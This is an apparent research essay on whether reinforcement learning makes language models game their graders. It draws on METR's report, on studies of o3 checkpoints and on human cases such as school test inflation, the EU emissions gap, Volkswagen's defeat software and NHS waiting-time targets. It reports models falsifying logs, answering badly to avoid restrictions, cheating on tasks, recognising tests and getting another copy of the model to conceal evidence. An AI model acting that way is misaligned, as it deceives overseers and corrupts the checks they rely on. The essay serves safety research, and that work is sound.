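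METR found the cheating partly reassuring. The model misbehaved openly and OpenAI reported incidents of its own, so METR thinks OpenAI would probably also have noticed something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It partly credits OpenAI's policy of not training models against what they write in their reasoning, since such training could teach them to hide their intentions. For the same reason, METR says it might become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less. The incidents OpenAI reported already included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* advises evaluators to examine whether a developer's training may be suppressing evidence of worse problems. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

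### Safety training

The o3 checkpoints that sided with the grader had not been through safety training, and nobody outside OpenAI used them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late checkpoint with the released o3 and found that the effect of the remaining training varied greatly between tests.

| Test | Attempts with metagaming, late checkpoint | Attempts with metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
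|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Answering badly to avoid restrictions | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the first row means the model learned to be honest for its own sake or learned to stop writing about oversight. A reader of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* pointed out that the released o3 also scored lower there than two other checkpoints, probably because of safety training. According to a quote in the same discussion, OpenAI's researchers saw reasoning about reward increase again when safety-trained models received more capabilities training, though they had not studied this in depth. If the result holds up, a developer who finishes with capabilities training may undo part of what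 safety training achieved.

### Can the method keep working?

Højmark and colleagues also tried a simpler test, in which the prompt states what the grader and the other party prefer. Both o3 checkpoints sided with the grader, but the late one did so no more than the early one, and often less. GPT-5.5, a later, safety-trained model, gave unstable results. In two comparisons where the user's message described the conflict, it favored the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points. When the researchers added one line labeling the exercise a "subtle bug" task, it leaned against the grader by 9 and 5 points. In some attempts it wrote that the stated preference might be a trap.

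The researchers conclude that models recognize the test when the prompt describes it, and that implanted beliefs avoid this problem. Their reasoning is partly circular, because they had expected reward-seeking to increase during training, and they distrust the simpler prompt-based test partly because it didn't show an increase. They also have independent reasons to distrust it: the late checkpoint was worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its response to anything in a prompt, and it speculated more about being tested. But they acknowledge that their evidence from the simpler test fits either conclusion.

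Implanting beliefs also has problems. Training on 9,200 documents produces a slightly different model, and the researchers did not check broadly for other changes in its behavior. They also had to refine the documents and the training extensively before the method worked, so finding no reward-seeking in a new model might only mean that the model hadn't adopted the beliefs. A sufficiently capable model might also notice that someone had planted a belief. The researchers searched about 80,000 attempts for written signs of such doubt and found one, which is encouraging for these models but can't rule out unwritten doubts.

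The tasks were also narrow, mostly short programming problems, and the beliefs concerned an automated grader. Uuk and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found no study whose results they could confidently extend to real-world use, and this study has the same weakness. Its comparisons between the grader and users come closest to testing human approval, but those users are only people with preferences about code, and nothing suggests that their ratings train the model. A model trained mainly on human ratings might turn toward its raters in the same way, or the ratings might be too inconsistent to teach it much about them.

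### What each position should conclude

Supporters of the threshold argument now have good evidence for a claim that Cotra could defend only by argument in 2022. Reinforcement learning can make a frontier model act on what it believes its grader wants, even when its developers want something else and following the grader means breaking a promise. But the results don't locate a threshold. They also suggest a different cause from the one in the argument, since the early checkpoint knew the grader's preferences too but acted on them much less. The results don't show that the model switched completely to following its grader, either. The grader's influence varied from task to task, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does in particular settings.

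Two findings support the expectation of gradual change. The average gap grew over the run, and OpenAI's researchers noticed the model's interest in graders while it was still writing about it. There is less reason to be confident that developers will always get such a warning. In Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, researchers could detect some awareness of graders only with tools that read the models' internal activity. In one of the tests of o3, the written signs nearly vanished after safety training, and the researchers can't yet explain why.

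The reply that approval training need not produce a model that seeks approval is still true, but it poorly predicts what training did to o3, or to the copy of gpt-oss-120b that learned to cheat. Turner's more specific prediction still holds, because it would fail only if a model reliably chose reward across varied tasks and also tried to influence the reward itself, and no model in the July study did both. The study doesn't show why a model follows its grader. The model might want approval for its own sake, want to avoid further changes to itself, or have learned that the grader is usually the best guide to what a task requires. In the last case, a developer might be able to correct the model by giving it a better guide.

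## How people learn to game those who evaluate them

Cotra supports the threshold argument with human examples such as tax planning, office politics and p-hacking (rerunning an analysis until the result looks significant). These examples show that people exploit rules they understand, but not how quickly the exploitation grew, which we would need to know to tell a threshold from a gradual change.

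The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. Bevan and Hood (2006) explain in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that this happens because people change their conduct when they know that someone will use the data they produce to control them. Campbell's law, from the social scientist Donald Campbell, holds that the more a number counts in public decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the work it was meant to track. Both generalizations predict gaming, but neither gives a rate. Estimating one requires cases in which somebody kept measuring both the score and the thing it stood for.

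### A school district changes its test

In the 1980s, many American states and school districts began holding schools accountable for their test scores. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied third-graders in a large, poor urban district that they had promised not to name. Until spring 1986, the district used a commercial multiple-choice test, Test C. From 1987 it used a similar one, Test B. The district published results as grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is the average for third-graders tested in spring and each tenth is one month of school.

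In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 in the last year of Test C and 3.7 in the first year of Test B. By 1990 the median had risen to 4.3, with much of the recovery between the first and second years. The published scores therefore made students appear to be doing slightly better than before the switch from Test C. The researchers then gave Test C to 840 students in 36 schools, and the median school scored only 3.83.

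Part of the original fall occurred because Test B's publisher had set its averages more recently, when students were scoring higher. Rescoring Test C against newer averages lowered scores by a month or two. If the effect on Test B was similar, most of the five-and-a-half-month fall came from students' unfamiliarity with the new test.

The students might also have made less effort on a test that didn't count. To check, the researchers gave some of them a second version of Test B, with different questions of the same kind, and their scores were within a month of their official ones. If teachers had drilled students only on the exact questions in the official version, scores on the second version should have dropped, unless the extra practice made up the difference. Teachers had apparently learned which kinds of question were on Test B, and this helped students with new questions of those kinds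 but not with a different test. On a test that the researchers wrote themselves, which covered the same content partly through open-ended questions, students scored seven months lower in mathematics than on Test B, even after an adjustment for the researchers' test being harder.

The gains from learning the test varied by school and subject. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year higher in mathematics on Test B than on Test C, one of them by more than three years, while five others scored slightly higher on Test C. Even within this one district, reading scores did not recover as quickly as mathematics scores. The median school lost eight months in reading when the test changed and had regained only one month by 1990.

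Changing the test was the only check on gaming that the researchers could observe, and in mathematics its effect wore off within a few years. Penalties and conscience probably did little, because preparing students for a test is legal and many people considered it good teaching. The harm came from what teachers left out. Lorrie Shepard, one of the researchers, later wrote in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (Issues in Science and Technology) that when tests covered only simple skills, teachers did not spend time on more demanding kinds of thinking.

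The study can't establish whether the students' mathematics improved. Schools had been preparing for Test C in 1986, so the score from that year was probably inflated too, and the drop from 4.25 to 3.83 on that test doesn't necessarily reflect lost knowledge. *Source of Lake Wobegon* objects that the wider case for inflated scores rests heavily on this one study, whose district and tests are unidentified. The objection is fair, but secrecy was a condition of access. Another district withdrew weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified.

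### Carmakers and the laboratory

The European Union measured new cars' carbon dioxide emissions in a laboratory, using a driving cycle that it last amended in the 1990s and began to replace in 2017. In 2009 it set limits on each manufacturer's average emissions, with penalties for exceeding them. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, compared the laboratory figures with fuel use on the road in a series of reports. The sixth, *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), covers about 1.3 million cars.

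The table shows averages for new cars in grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer. The road figures are estimates based on a German website where drivers record their fuel use, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Year | Laboratory | Road | Excess on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
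| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

Drivers who record their fuel use may be unusual, but a smaller German survey designed to represent the population gave similar results. Combining all 15 of the ICCT's sources gives a gap of 8 percent in 2001 and 39 percent in 2017.

The gap grew by a little over one percentage point a year from 2001 to 2008, and by about three a year from 2008 to 2015. The driving cycle did not change over those years, so carmakers had no new test to learn, but the limits had made a low laboratory reading more valuable.

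Carmakers had to know the detailed rules of the test procedure. They supplied the figures for air and rolling resistance that the laboratory used to simulate a road, and independent testers measured higher resistance. Tietge and colleagues cite one estimate that the carmakers' figures explain more than a third of the gap, and another that tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory explain more than half. Some of the gap involved no gaming. For instance, air conditioning uses fuel on the road but is off during the test.

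The gap for a particular model also tended to rise sharply when its maker redesigned it. The average across models rose steadily because makers redesign different models in different years.

The gap stopped growing after 2015. Tietge and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that carmakers had met their 2015 targets, had perhaps used up most of the loopholes, and faced closer scrutiny. A more realistic laboratory test followed in 2017. The ICCT's *The gap between real-world and official values for CO2 emissions* put the gap under the new test at 8 percent in 2018 and 14 percent by 2022. In *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) give a lower estimate from drivers' records, 11 to 12 percent for 2021 to 2023, but also find the gap rising. Fuel meters built into about 8 million cars show a gap of 18 percent for cars registered in 2021 and 19 percent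 for those registered in 2023. The European Commission lists these meters among recent reforms, along with a requirement that national authorities test cars already in use.

Real performance did improve, but much less than the official figures. Between 2001 and 2017, laboratory emissions fell by 51 grams per kilometer and estimated road emissions by 19. Cars with engines did worse from 2018 to 2023, when their official emissions fell by 16 percent and their road emissions by about 1 percent. Plug-in hybrids account for some of this difference. Those registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official value, mainly because the test overstates how much people drive them on electricity. A carmaker can benefit from that error just by selling more plug-in hybrids.

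### Software that recognized the test

Volkswagen cheated on a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides, by using software rather than making small adjustments to each new model. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company equipped certain diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. The software recognized a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

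Volkswagen's software could recognize an emissions test from a few measurements that matched the published procedure, which was much easier than predicting a person's judgment. Once the software existed, Volkswagen could copy it into other cars, and it defeated the test fully from the day each car left the factory. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* covers model years 2009 to 2015. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that Volkswagen admitted installing the software in nearly half a million American vehicles.

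American law already banned such software, but the ban did not stop Volkswagen. A heavy penalty may even favor schemes like this one, which are rarely caught. The cars passed their laboratory tests, and more tests of the same kind would have found nothing. Testing the cars on ordinary roads would have removed the signs that the software used to recognize a test. Of the human cases, this one is closest to what Ngo and colleagues feared, that models would behave well except where they predicted nobody would notice misbehavior.

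### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001, the British government gave each English health care organization a yearly rating of up to three stars. The rating combined about 50 kinds of target, but the few that mattered most were mainly about waiting times. The government published the ratings, and managers who did badly risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood call this system "targets and terror."

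Reported performance improved quickly. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004. From 1996, ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some managed only 40 percent in 1999–2000. When this became a key target for the star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service reached nearly 70 percent within a year.

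Some of the improvement existed only in the records. A third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times, and one graph of response times has a spike at eight minutes, where it should decline smoothly. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff could be sure of seeing them within four hours of entering. Others moved trolleys into hallways and counted them as beds. Staff could think of these tricks without special insight because the government had told them exactly what it would measure, and it often relied on records they kept themselves.

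Other tricks harmed patients whose care the targets did not cover. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by canceling and delaying follow-up visits, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

Nobody knows how fast this gaming grew, because nobody audited the data systematically. Bevan and Hood found only scattered inquiries, which identified gaming in 7 to 33 percent of organizations. Conscience restrained some people. Of nine hospital organizations that had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, four found the problem themselves, but in the other five it emerged only after outside pressure. One London hospital twice reported its own poor results in heart and lung transplants and stopped performing them before the government withdrew its status as a transplant center.

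Patients did get faster care, though how much faster is uncertain. In surveys, the share who said they had spent less than four hours in an emergency department rose from 69 percent in 2002–03 to 77 percent in 2004–05, when the official figure was 96 percent. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, and in March 2003 between 10 and 22 percent of patients on their waiting lists had waited more than a year for admission, while England reported almost none. The LSE, Bevan's university, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins, who has no doubt that the targets worked. Bevan and Hood are more cautious because the comparison between countries uses reported figures, which gaming could have affected.

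They recommend making assessment less predictable. The government could publish its general standards in advance and the exact measures only afterward, and inspectors could visit at random. This would have helped somewhat against every trick described here, since each depended on knowing what the evaluator would look at and when.

### What carries over to models

In each of these cases, gaming followed a rise in the stakes and didn't depend on people first becoming able to predict a subtle evaluator. Carmakers had known the driving cycle for years before the gap began to grow quickly, and ambulance managers had known about the eight-minute target since 1996. As with the early o3 checkpoint, knowing what the evaluator wanted was not enough to cause gaming.

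People also gamed selectively, since they could exploit the evaluator without abandoning the task. Hospitals treated patients faster while also adjusting records, and engineers made cars somewhat more efficient while also tuning them for laboratory tests. When a score still measured something real, doing some of the work was usually the easiest way to earn most of the points.

Replacing the evaluator helped in both the school and the emissions cases, but a replacement of the same type helped only briefly. Test B was another multiple-choice test, and schools had caught up in mathematics within about three years. The new emissions test was closer to ordinary driving and cut the gap substantially, though the gap has since grown from that lower level. A developer who changes raters without changing what they can see can probably expect the same result as the school district.

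### Where the comparison breaks down

The people in these cases learned more about one evaluator but did not become more intelligent over the period, so we can't use them to locate a threshold in ability. The closest equivalent is a single model during training, not a series of increasingly able models. If there is a level of understanding above which agents game their evaluators, adults had passed it long before these data were collected.

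The smoothness of the human curves is also weak evidence about models. Suppose one in ten of the schools not yet using a trick discovers it each year, and a school's scores jump as soon as it does. After one year 10 percent of schools use the trick, and after five years 41 percent, so the district's average rises gradually even though no school changed gradually. A trained model is more like one school than like the district, because the model and all its copies can use a trick as soon as training has strengthened it. Volkswagen's software spread in this way, and its history looks much more like a jump than the industry's slow drift does.

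The slow spread also gave outsiders time to track the problem. The ICCT could publish yearly reports on a gap that took more than a decade to peak, but an AI developer may have only the length of a training run to notice a similar one.

People also have motives that the evaluation did not create. Most teachers wanted children to learn before anyone ranked their schools, and a bonus can change what a teacher does without changing what she cares about. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can change a model's honest habits themselves. Bevan and Hood argue that targets can also gradually turn honest managers into gamers, as they learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. But a manager makes only a few such decisions a year and can resign, while a model in training may go through millions of attempts and has no equivalent of resigning.

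An organization that cheats has to trust its staff to keep quiet. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing home inspections in the United States and Australia, where an employee gave the inspectors a useful tip in nearly every inspection. A single model has no colleagues to report it, and a second model used to monitor it may share its blind spots.

Each of these cases came to light because a second measure existed, such as a different test, a fuel record or a patient's memory of how long she waited. Gaming that left no trace outside the official score is missing from the record, so the human evidence probably understates how common gaming is. Bevan and Hood had little evidence on the clinical quality of most hospital care because nobody had usable data on it, but they cite a study of adult critical care that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and its clinical results.
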